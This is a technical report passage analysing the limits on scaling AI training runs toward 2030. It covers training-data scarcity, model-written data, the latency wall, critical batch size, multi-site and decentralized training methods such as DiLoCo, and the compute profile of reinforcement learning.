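The developers of the largest models don't publish the size of their training sets, so the public figures come from open-weight models and a few technical reports. Most of the table comes from the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), which quotes developers' statements. The token count for DeepSeek V4 comes from Kili Technology, its parameter count from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, and the Microsoft row from *MAI-Thinking-1*, a blogger's summary of the company's report. The last column applies C = 6ND, using active parameters for N.

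| Model | Developer | Released | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 trillion | 4e24 FLOP |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 5e24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion | 6e24 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 7e24 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | 2026 | 30 trillion | 6e24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 32 trillion | 9e24 |

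Training sets for language models had been growing 2.7x a year, but none of the 2026 figures is higher than Meta's from April 2025. This could be an early sign of scarcity, or these developers may have seen no benefit in more data for models this small, which already had at least 600 tokens per active parameter. All six runs used less than 1% of the compute of GPT-6 Astra. At 20 to 100 tokens per parameter, a run of Astra's size would need 60 trillion to 130 trillion tokens if all its compute went to pretraining.

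The counts are also not strictly comparable, because developers divide text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens that would count as more than 15 trillion under other schemes.

### The case that good text is already scarce

Starting from 500 trillion may be too optimistic. Developers want clear explanations, correct mathematics and working code, and the web has far less of these than of text in general. The largest models are also mixtures of experts, which seem to need more tokens for each active parameter. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could lower the limit set by data at least tenfold, but leaves it out because researchers don't understand well how such models scale.

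The table below shows how many passes a run would have to make over 100 trillion tokens of good text. The first row uses the computation that Colossus 2's chips in November 2026 could do in 100 days at 8-bit precision. The second uses the limit for Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028.

| Run | Passes at 20 tokens per parameter | Passes at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026: 1e28 FLOP | 1.8 | 4 |
| 2028: 6e28 FLOP | 4.5 | 10 |
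| 2030: 2e29 FLOP | 8 | 18 |

Under Chai and Xiong's formula, repeated text falls to half its value after about eight passes at 100 tokens per parameter. The pessimistic case therefore looks premature for 2026 hardware, unless there are only 50 trillion tokens of good text or less, which would double every number in the table. The case looks strong for 2028. A developer could make fewer passes by going back to 20 tokens per parameter, but the model would then have more than twice as many active parameters and cost correspondingly more to serve.

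Better training methods may help most where good text is scarcest. Kim and colleagues worked with a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages. By repeating data and averaging models, they got better results from 4 billion tokens than the usual method got from the whole collection.

### Text written by models

The answer depends most on whether models can write useful training data for their successors, which Epoch AI left out of its range. It estimated that an existing model, by reasoning step by step, could write good enough data for a model trained with ten times as much compute, and that writing the data would take about as much compute as the training itself. Data would then no longer limit the size of a run, but would roughly double the compute it needs. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Elsewhere errors are harder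 to catch, and models trained repeatedly on model-written text can lose variety and accuracy. Developers already use a lot of model-written data. Models wrote more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used for Arcee's Trinity Large, and most of what they wrote was based on web text. In the data released with *K2-Horizon* (2026), ordinary web and question-answering text makes up only a quarter of the total by size, and most of the rest is worked solutions, reasoning and rewritten text. A rewritten page contains few new facts, so it is probably worth less than a fresh page, though more than a repeat of the original. Even so, if model-written text added the equivalent of only another 100 trillion good tokens to the first 100 trillion, the ceiling with five passes over the data would rise from 7.5e28 to 3e29 FLOP, about what a 10 GW campus could support.

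## Latency and data movement inside a training run

If each batch holds 60 million tokens, a run of 2e29 FLOP on 820 trillion tokens takes about 14 million updates. Over 200 days, that leaves 1.3 seconds for each. A developer who wanted to finish in 20 days would have to make every update ten times faster. Adding chips would help only up to a point, because chips can divide the arithmetic within an update, but the updates still have to happen in sequence. Each update also has to pass through the model's layers one after another, forward and then backward, and each layer takes some minimum time, however many chips share its work.

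### How chips divide the work

Nearly all the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying large matrices, or grids of numbers. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide this arithmetic among chips.

| Method | What each group of chips handles | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and part of the batch | Proposed changes to every parameter, once per update |
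| Pipeline parallelism | Several consecutive layers | Each stage's output, passed to the next stage |
| Tensor parallelism | A piece of each matrix | Partial results, after every one or two multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens on their way to and from the experts, at every layer |

In data parallelism, the chips average the changes they compute for each copy of the model, so that every copy gets the same update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that each copy has to receive about two numbers per parameter, however many copies there are. But every copy needs its own share of the batch, so the batch size limits the number of copies.

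Pipeline parallelism moves little data but can leave chips idle while they wait for earlier stages. If a batch goes through P stages in m pieces, the idle share of the time is:

(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With eight stages and an undivided batch, chips are idle seven-eighths of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces the idle time to 18%. Newer schedules can fill that time completely with work that no other stage is waiting for, but with eight stages they need the batch cut into at least 15 pieces.

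Tensor parallelism requires the most frequent communication, so developers have usually kept it within a server, where Nvidia's NVLink connects eight chips at high speed. Large runs combine several kinds of parallelism to reduce total traffic. For example, the training run for the open model Falcon-180B used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 chips (64 × 8 × 8).

### The latency wall

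Epoch AI estimated in 2024 how large a run could get before the minimum time per layer made it impossible to finish. A layer performs four matrix multiplications in sequence, and the forward and backward passes make that eight per update. Even a tiny multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) on Nvidia's A100, because starting and finishing it takes a fixed time. Combining the results from chips in the same server adds about 9.2 microseconds:

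8 × (4.5 + 9.2) ≈ 110 microseconds per layer

The shortest possible run is then:

time per layer × number of layers × number of updates

The number of updates is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. For the number of layers, L, Epoch AI used a curve that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had fitted to the models in Hoffmann's Chinchilla study, where N is the number of parameters:

L = 0.088 × N^0.27

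Epoch AI describes the number of layers as roughly the cube root of the parameter count, N. This gives the right growth rate but omits a constant of about 0.01. A model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers. If the constant were left out, it would have 89,000 layers and take more than 70 years to train.

The table applies these formulas with 20 tokens per parameter and batches of 60 million tokens, the rumored batch size for GPT-4. The first two columns show the largest runs that fit into about nine months.

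| | Delays within servers only | Delays between servers included | A run of 2e29 FLOP, same delays between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per layer | 110 microseconds | 400 microseconds | 400 microseconds |
| Parameters | 700 trillion | 240 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Layers | 900 | 670 | 420 |
| Updates | 233 million | 80 million | 14 million |
| Minimum time per update | 0.10 seconds | 0.27 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
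| Minimum length of run | 270 days | 250 days | 26 days |
| Total | 6e31 FLOP | 7e30 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP |

The second column is more realistic because a very large run has to split each matrix among more chips than one server holds. On a standard network, the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of servers exchanging results. Epoch AI's example is a cluster of 300 million H100s that splits each matrix among 2,000 chips, so 16 servers must combine results after each multiplication. Each exchange takes about 50 microseconds, for a total of about 400 microseconds per layer. Spreading the run across distant sites would add much longer delays.

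These limits are far above what the power supply is likely to allow by 2030. A pretraining run of 2e29 FLOP could in principle finish in 26 days, so a 200-day schedule is almost eight times the minimum. Training on 100 tokens per parameter, as some mixture-of-experts models may need, would raise the minimum to about 47 days. Reinforcement learning has a separate sequential limit because a model generates its answers one token at a time.

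The ceiling rises roughly with the 1.6th power of the batch size and of the run length, so doubling the batch size triples the largest possible run, and cutting the run from nine months to 200 days lowers the ceiling by about 40%. Epoch AI put the ceiling between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP, allowing for uncertainty in the inputs and assuming that batch size can grow with model size.

### Where efficiency starts to fall

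Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate an upper limit on training runs of about 2e31 FLOP, but they also found that chips become less efficient in runs above about 2e28 FLOP. The lower threshold matters more for 2030 because a large campus could power a run ten times that size.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the lower threshold as the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Utilization falls because chips spend more of their time waiting for data. An H100 can perform 2e15 8-bit operations a second but can read only 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it needs to multiply matrices of about 900 rows and columns. Splitting a run among more chips gives each of them smaller matrices, and halving the sides of the matrices cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. The links between chips cause a similar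 problem.

A developer can go past 2e28 FLOP by paying for more chips, but utilization in this range falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. A run ten times larger would therefore need 22 to 32 times as many chips to finish in the same time. At 2e31 FLOP, extra chips no longer help, because the run already consists of the shortest possible steps, one after another.

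The calculation behind the 2e31 figure assumes a three-month run, batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, and four multiplications per layer at 9 microseconds each. Epoch AI assumed a much longer run and much larger batches, but also a far deeper model with longer delays, so the two results are close partly by luck. With a nine-month run, the same inputs would give about 2e32 FLOP.

In a simplified version of the model, the efficiency threshold also rises with the square of the run's duration, so a 200-day run could reach about 1e29 FLOP before losing much efficiency. At 2e29 FLOP, utilization would then be 20% to 30% lower than at the threshold. A developer who could otherwise achieve 40% utilization would get about 30% and would need a third more chips than this report's earlier figures imply.

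Faster chips don't necessarily raise the threshold. It was 3e28 FLOP for the A100 but 2e28 for the newer H100, because Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than memory and network speed. In the simplified model, doubling arithmetic speed alone cuts the threshold to a sixteenth, while doubling all three speeds raises it fourfold. The model leaves out chip failures and some communication, so actual utilization would probably be somewhat lower than it predicts.

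### How large a batch can get

Larger batches would raise both thresholds, because they mean fewer updates and more work to divide within each one. But their benefit shrinks as they grow. Each batch is used to estimate the best direction in which to change the parameters. Enlarging a small batch helps a lot because its estimate is noisy. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch again uses twice the computation for almost the same update.

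McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. The noise scale measures how much the best direction varies from one training example to another, compared with the strength of the average signal:

progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

A batch equal to the noise scale makes half the maximum progress. Over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between tokens and updates, where B is the batch size and B* is the critical batch size:

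tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B / B*)

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + B* / B)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of updates. At a fifth of that size, it needs only 20% more tokens than the minimum but six times the minimum number of updates. At five times the critical size, it needs only 20% more updates than the minimum but six times the minimum number of tokens, so most of the computation is wasted.

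McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises as a model's predictions improve and does not directly depend much on the model's size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred from this that the critical batch grows with about the sixth root of training compute. Their baseline allows a batch of roughly 27 million tokens at 2e28 FLOP.

Later measurements are more favorable. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) varied model size and data separately, using models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. When the amount of data was fixed, the critical batch size was almost the same for larger models as for smaller ones. When model size was fixed, it grew as the number of training tokens raised to the power of about 0.47. Training on ten times as much text at the critical batch size therefore takes only about 3.4 times as many updates.

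*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the critical batch depends on data and not on model size, using hundreds of models trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the number of updates needed to reach a given level of performance depends far more on data than on model size. The absolute sizes of the critical batch are harder to compare because definitions differ. Zhang and colleagues define it as the batch that needs 20% more tokens, while Bergsma and colleagues use the older definition of twice the minimum. On the curve above, the older definition makes the same model's critical batch five times larger. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) warns against a third approach, looking for a bend in a graph, since a curve can have several bends or none that marks a critical size.

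For a run of 2e29 FLOP on 820 trillion tokens, two published versions of Zhang's formula give batch sizes of 180 million and 230 million tokens. With batches of 200 million tokens and 400 microseconds per layer, the minimum length of that run would fall from 26 days to 8, and the nine-month ceiling would rise from 7e30 to about 5e31 FLOP. When Epoch AI put Zhang's formula into the full model, the efficiency threshold rose even more, from 2e28 to 3e30 FLOP, well above any run that a single campus could power in 2030.

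That is a long extrapolation, because 820 trillion tokens is more than 30,000 times as much text as Zhang and colleagues used for any model. In the nearest test at a realistic scale, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Nvidia researchers Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 1 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. They compared optimizers, the methods that convert measured errors into changes to the parameters. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately and did worse with very large batches. Muon and SOAP, which account for relationships among the parameters in a matrix, kept their efficiency with batches of up to 100 million tokens. For the same amount of training data, Zhang's formula would give batches of only about 10 million to 17 million tokens.

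This is probably the best evidence that batch size won't be a serious obstacle. A batch of 100 million tokens is larger than the one in Epoch AI's derivation of the wall. These models were trained on only a few thousandths as much text as a run of 2e29 FLOP would use, and the critical batch size should increase with more data.

Smaller experiments suggest that optimizers could improve further. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) tested the Gauss-Newton method, which uses much fuller information about how the error changes as parameters move. With batches of 240 million tokens, the method reached a target in 54 updates. Muon needed 16 times as many with batches of 40 million tokens, and larger batches gave it almost no further gain. The result shows how few updates training might need, but developers could not do this today with a large model, because calculating such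 information in full is normally impractical at that size.

Large batches also require care. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. Starting with a small batch size and increasing it during the run let a 1-billion-parameter model match its original performance with 43% fewer updates. *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods* (2026) concludes that large batches need not hurt performance if developers adjust the text sequence length and the size of each parameter change to match. Some developers of large models already vary the batch size during training, but according to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), they have not disclosed the principles behind their schedules.

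### Faster links, sparse models and fewer layers

Developers can also raise the efficiency threshold by connecting more chips with high-speed links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s with different networks. The table shows the largest run possible before utilization falls below their 80% mark. Sparse models are mixtures of experts, while dense models use all their parameters for every token.

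| Network | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip servers on a standard network | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| Both improvements | 5e31 | 1e32 |

NVLink speed throughout the cluster would be enough for a run of 2e29 FLOP, even with the cautious assumption about batch sizes, but developers may not need that speed everywhere. Nvidia already sold a system in 2024 that joined many servers with much faster links, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that such links would allow efficient runs of around 1e30 FLOP. Money would be a bigger problem at that size, since they calculated that renting enough H100s would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 prices.

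Latency is harder to reduce than bandwidth is to increase. It has improved more slowly than any other relevant hardware measure since 2017, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut may be the most that anything like current technology allows. That would raise the latency wall by up to a factor of 100. Developers can achieve part of that cut by putting more chips in each server or connecting servers more directly, which costs more in cables and switches. Software changes can also reduce latency. For Llama 3.1, Meta modified Nvidia's communication library and said the changes could save tens of microseconds per exchange.

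Sparse models make large batches easier to use, because each expert processes only part of the batch. If a model sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, a batch of 100 million tokens gives each expert about 3 million. The parts of the model that every token passes through still train on the full 100 million, which is why Khona and colleagues consider the choice of optimizer so important. The simulation is probably too favorable to sparse models, because it sends each token to only one expert per layer and so leaves out the communication needed to combine results from several experts.

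Each update would take less time in a model with fewer layers. Halving the number of layers would raise the latency wall three- to fourfold, if the model performed as well, and some evidence suggests it might. Researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance, according to Epoch AI. Two of the Nvidia models that Khona and colleagues used have 52 layers each, although one has more than twice as many parameters as the other. Zhang and colleagues also found that making a model wider instead of deeper has about the same effect on its critical batch. Hoffmann and colleagues never tested whether the depths they chose were the best, so the curve behind the latency estimates reflects the depths developers chose and may overstate how many layers a very large model needs.

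## Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can split a training run among several sites. In multi-site training, one developer links data centers it owns or leases with dedicated fiber. In decentralized training, many independent owners contribute machines over the ordinary internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of multi-site training and INTELLECT-1, a small model from the startup Prime Intellect, as an example of decentralized training. Epoch AI often calls both "decentralized," which can make its estimates confusing.

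The simplest way to use several sites is data parallelism, with a full copy of the model at each one. The delays inside each site stay the same, but before every update the sites must exchange proposed changes over long distances, and each site has to send a lot of data.

### Distance and bandwidth

Epoch AI calculated in 2024 how far each of these would limit a 300-day run with batches of 60 million tokens. For distance, it imagined an 11,000 km loop of fiber joining the major US data centers. Light travels through fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around the loop. Each update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds:

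300 days / 0.11 seconds ≈ 240 million updates

240 million × 60 million tokens ≈ 1.4e16 tokens

At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a run of 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the size of the 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch AI projected for 2030.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, sets a much lower limit. Epoch AI took the example of a single network switch that handles 51.2 terabits a second. A model with 16 trillion parameters, using 8 bits for each, would need this long to share one update:

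2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits / 51.2 trillion bits per second = 5 seconds

A 300-day run could fit about 5 million of these updates. They would cover 310 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter, and the run would use only 3e28 FLOP.

The limit on run size rises in proportion to bandwidth. Doubling the size of the model doubles the data sent in each update and, because the model needs twice as many tokens, also doubles the number of updates. The run is then four times larger, and its exchanges take four times as long in total. By the same method, a 200-day run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 11 of these switches on each link, if the chips can keep computing while the data moves. Epoch AI thinks 8 to 32 switches per link are achievable and expects each switch to be 7 to 17 times faster by the end of the decade. It estimates that links could carry 4 to 20 petabits a second by 2030 (a petabit is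 1,000 terabits), enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

### How much power a network could use

Epoch AI also estimated how much power one developer could gather across the United States. It started from about 40 GW of data center capacity in 2024, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The leading company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one run:

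30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI estimated a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. Its central estimate of 8 GW is below the 10 GW it thought a single local grid might supply, so only the upper part of the range exceeds what one region could provide.

Two of the inputs now look wrong. The chips likely to be sold worldwide by the end of 2029 would need more than 100 GW, so 30 GW for AI in the United States is probably too low. But the 80% share assumed for one run is probably too high, since GPT-4.5 seems to have used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips. These errors may roughly cancel out, and 8 GW is still a reasonable central estimate.

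### A 10 GW run at 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* worked through a specific example. It found 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States that each had roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A developer would build a data center near each plant and connect them all with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Together they would have 10 GW of power and 3.7 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, enough for a run of 5e28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization. (Chips available in 2030 would do several times more.)

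The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed that the whole run was pretraining because RL is easier to spread across sites. It chose batches of 1.1 billion tokens, using the work of Bergsma and colleagues on critical batch size. The run then needs 1.8 million updates and has 4.8 seconds for each.

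With links of 6 petabits a second, the sites could exchange their changes in about 220 milliseconds, only 24 of which are due to distance. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer, adding at most five days.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fiber | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Data center buildings | $90 billion |
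| Racks of chips | $150 billion |

The network costs $410 million, less than 0.2% of the total. Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but most of the cost of laying fiber is digging the trench, so adding strands is cheap.

The five-day estimate depends on the batch size. The largest batches that Khona and colleagues tested on large models had 100 million tokens. At that size, the run would have only 0.43 seconds for each update, and an exchange of 220 milliseconds could add 50 days to a 100-day run. Tripling the bandwidth would cut the delay to about 20 days and cost roughly $300 million more. Overlapping the exchange with computation would reduce the delay further. The conclusion that a developer could afford such a network therefore seems sound, but the run might lose more time than Epoch AI estimated.

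Utilities may find this plan easier to accept than a single 10 GW campus. Smaller connections need fewer new power lines, and a utility could more easily find another customer if an AI company failed. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if they cut their power use during about 22 hours a year. But a developer would need permits in many states, and each network link could fail. A future training method might also need to send much more data than the network could carry. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to spread a run across sites only when they have no better option.

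One of the paper's arguments for spreading training across several sites has weakened. In 2025 it found no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, but OpenAI's Texas campus is now due to have 2.3 GW of on-site engines.

### What developers have done so far

Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, but their number and distance apart are unclear. For Gemini 2.5, Google split the work among nearby buildings. Epoch AI guesses that there were two to four, possibly on one campus, and that they used 20 to 200 MW. OpenAI used several sites for GPT-4.5. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the method by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

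Microsoft has made the clearest commitment to long-distance training. It plans to link its large AI data centers, including the Fairwater sites, so that one run can use sites in several regions. Dylan Patel told Transformer that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. That is about 25 times the cost of Epoch AI's imagined network, although the fiber will presumably carry other traffic too. But linking two sites of unequal size does not add much. Fairwater Wisconsin is due to have 2.26 GW of IT power in 2028 and Fairwater Atlanta has 0.64 GW, so using both would allow a run only 28% larger than Wisconsin could support alone.

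In April 2026, Google described training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that the links between regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, about a millionth of what Epoch AI's network would need. The model was small and the run was a demonstration. In July, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described the method as research. None of these disclosures shows a frontier model trained at sites hundreds of kilometers apart.

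### How DiLoCo reduces communication

Google's demonstration used a version of DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method, which lets each site make many updates before it contacts the others:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for H ordinary updates. H is often between 30 and 500.
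3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the shared model. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, which is called momentum.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared model and begins the next round.

If θ is the shared model, θₘ is the copy at site m after its local updates, and there are M sites, the average in step 4 is:

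Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

With H at 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often. In the original test, eight groups of chips trained a 150-million-parameter model this way and reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computation. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. It rises when the groups communicate less often, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when the groups communicated every 1,000 updates than when they did so every 50.

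The original method still sends the whole model at once, so the links are idle most of the time and then very busy. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the parameters into groups and sends each group at a different time, while the chips continue training. Combined with 4-bit numbers, this cuts the required bandwidth about 100-fold, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

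Both versions have to wait for the slowest site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) describes the newest version, which removes that wait. A central program merges the changes from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens. In a simulation with eight data centers, this version needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

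Decoupled DiLoCo could also be useful on a single campus, because a failed chip interrupts only its own group. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, training with eight separate groups achieved 88% of the useful work possible without failures. Ordinary training achieved 58%, even with software that lets it continue without failed chips.

### How much quality DiLoCo loses

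*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's prediction error was when the copies communicated every 30 updates.

| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
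| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Quality falls as the number of copies rises, but it falls less for larger models. With two copies, the larger models did slightly better than they did with ordinary training. But with four copies, the shortfall relative to ordinary training was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. That may be because Charles and colleagues tuned the settings for the smaller models and only predicted them for the largest.

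A small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in compute. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the loss keeps growing at the same rate, training across 23 sites would lose about 45% of the compute, and training across 10,000 would need six times as much compute to get the same result. These losses are relative to DiLoCo with one copy, which did better than ordinary training, so the loss relative to ordinary training is somewhat smaller. A developer with fast fiber would probably do better to keep synchronizing at every update and accept a somewhat longer run.

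Google's later results are more encouraging. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups matched ordinary training on models of 2 billion, 5 billion and 9 billion parameters. Sixteen groups did slightly worse on a 2-billion-parameter model, though the team expects larger models and more data to narrow the gap. "Decoupled DiLoCo" also cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2e29 FLOP would train a model about 4,000 times larger than the largest in these comparisons, so it is too early to assume that the gap disappears at that size.

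### Decentralized training over the internet

Home internet connections are far too slow for sharing every update. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Decentralized projects therefore use DiLoCo or other methods that send much less data.

The largest such run that its developers have described is *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026), which combined DiLoCo with heavy compression. Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, stored as 2-bit numbers, and saved the remainder to add to later rounds. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds communicating, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

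Each participant in that run had to hold the whole model, which required at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used mostly consumer graphics cards instead. They divided the layers of their model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages and gave each machine only one stage. They also compressed the data passing between stages about 100-fold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, which achieved 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data center.

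The table uses C = 6ND for the FLOP totals.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | Up to 14 machines at once |
| Consilience (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3e23 | Not stated |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5e23 | At least 70, up to 20 at once |
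| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3e22 | 330 machines |

Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B. Covenant's training run was small mainly because it used so few chips. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, or about 135 chips if each used eight.

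Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown about 20x a year since 2020, compared with 5x for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031. But Covenant-72B, which came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1, was only eight times larger. That is growth of roughly 5x a year, which is too slow to close the gap.

Epoch AI looked at two other networks to judge how large these could grow. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, reached 2.4e18 FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total 2e25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3e27 FLOP. Bitcoin pays its participants, so a training network would probably need to offer similar rewards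 to attract that much investment.

Even 3e27 FLOP is only about three times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra and less than a fiftieth of a 2e29 FLOP run. Decentralized training is very unlikely to make the largest run of 2030 any bigger, but it could produce useful open models, and it would be harder for governments to monitor than a large data center.

### How much larger multi-site training could make a run

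Training across several sites can raise the limit that power supply places on the size of a run. Three campuses with 2.7 GW of total power each, the size planned for Fairwater Wisconsin, could support a 200-day run of about 2.7e29 FLOP with 2030 chips. Fairwater Wisconsin alone could support less than 1e29 FLOP.

The developer still needs enough chips to use that power. By the estimates in section six, one developer could devote 6.5 million to 31 million H100e to a single run in 2030. At the low end, the chips would need only 2.7 GW and would all fit at Fairwater Wisconsin, so a second site would not allow a larger run. At the high end, they would need about 13 GW, and spreading them over several sites would allow a run of about 4e29 FLOP, compared with 3e29 on a single 10 GW campus. To fill a 45 GW network, a developer would need 108 million H100e, more than its entire stock even in the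 high case.

Finding enough money and data becomes harder as the run grows. A 45 GW network would cost around $1.9 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 4e29 FLOP would need about 1,150 trillion tokens, 40% more than a run of 2e29 FLOP.

Through 2030, the ability to use several sites is probably most valuable as insurance against delays. A developer planning to train on a 7 GW campus could still do a run of 2e29 FLOP if only half the campus opened on time, provided the developer had about 3 GW and enough chips elsewhere and had already connected the sites with fiber.

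## How reinforcement learning changes the limits

In RL, the model has to produce its own training material during the run, whereas the text used in pretraining exists before the run begins. This changes which hardware the run needs, where that hardware can be and which resources run short.

### The training loop

The open model INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters, shows how the loop works. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how Prime Intellect trained it on mathematics and programming problems. Each round had three steps:

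1. Copies of the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems.
2. A program checked each mathematical answer or ran each piece of code against tests. Correct attempts scored 1 and incorrect ones 0, with a small penalty for missing a target length.
3. The training software compared each score with the average for the same problem, then adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

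If all 16 attempts at a problem were right, or all were wrong, the model could learn nothing from comparing them, so the software discarded them and requested more.

The third step uses the chips much as pretraining does, but the first step is inference, and its speed depends mainly on memory. To write one token, a chip has to read all the model's active weights. An H100 takes about 10 milliseconds to read 32 billion 8-bit weights, but only 0.03 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. It can write tokens for many attempts each time it reads the weights, but it would need about 300 attempts to keep its arithmetic units busy. Each attempt also takes up more memory as it gets longer, so long attempts can fill the chip's memory well before it reaches 300. Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5% to 20% utilization, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining.

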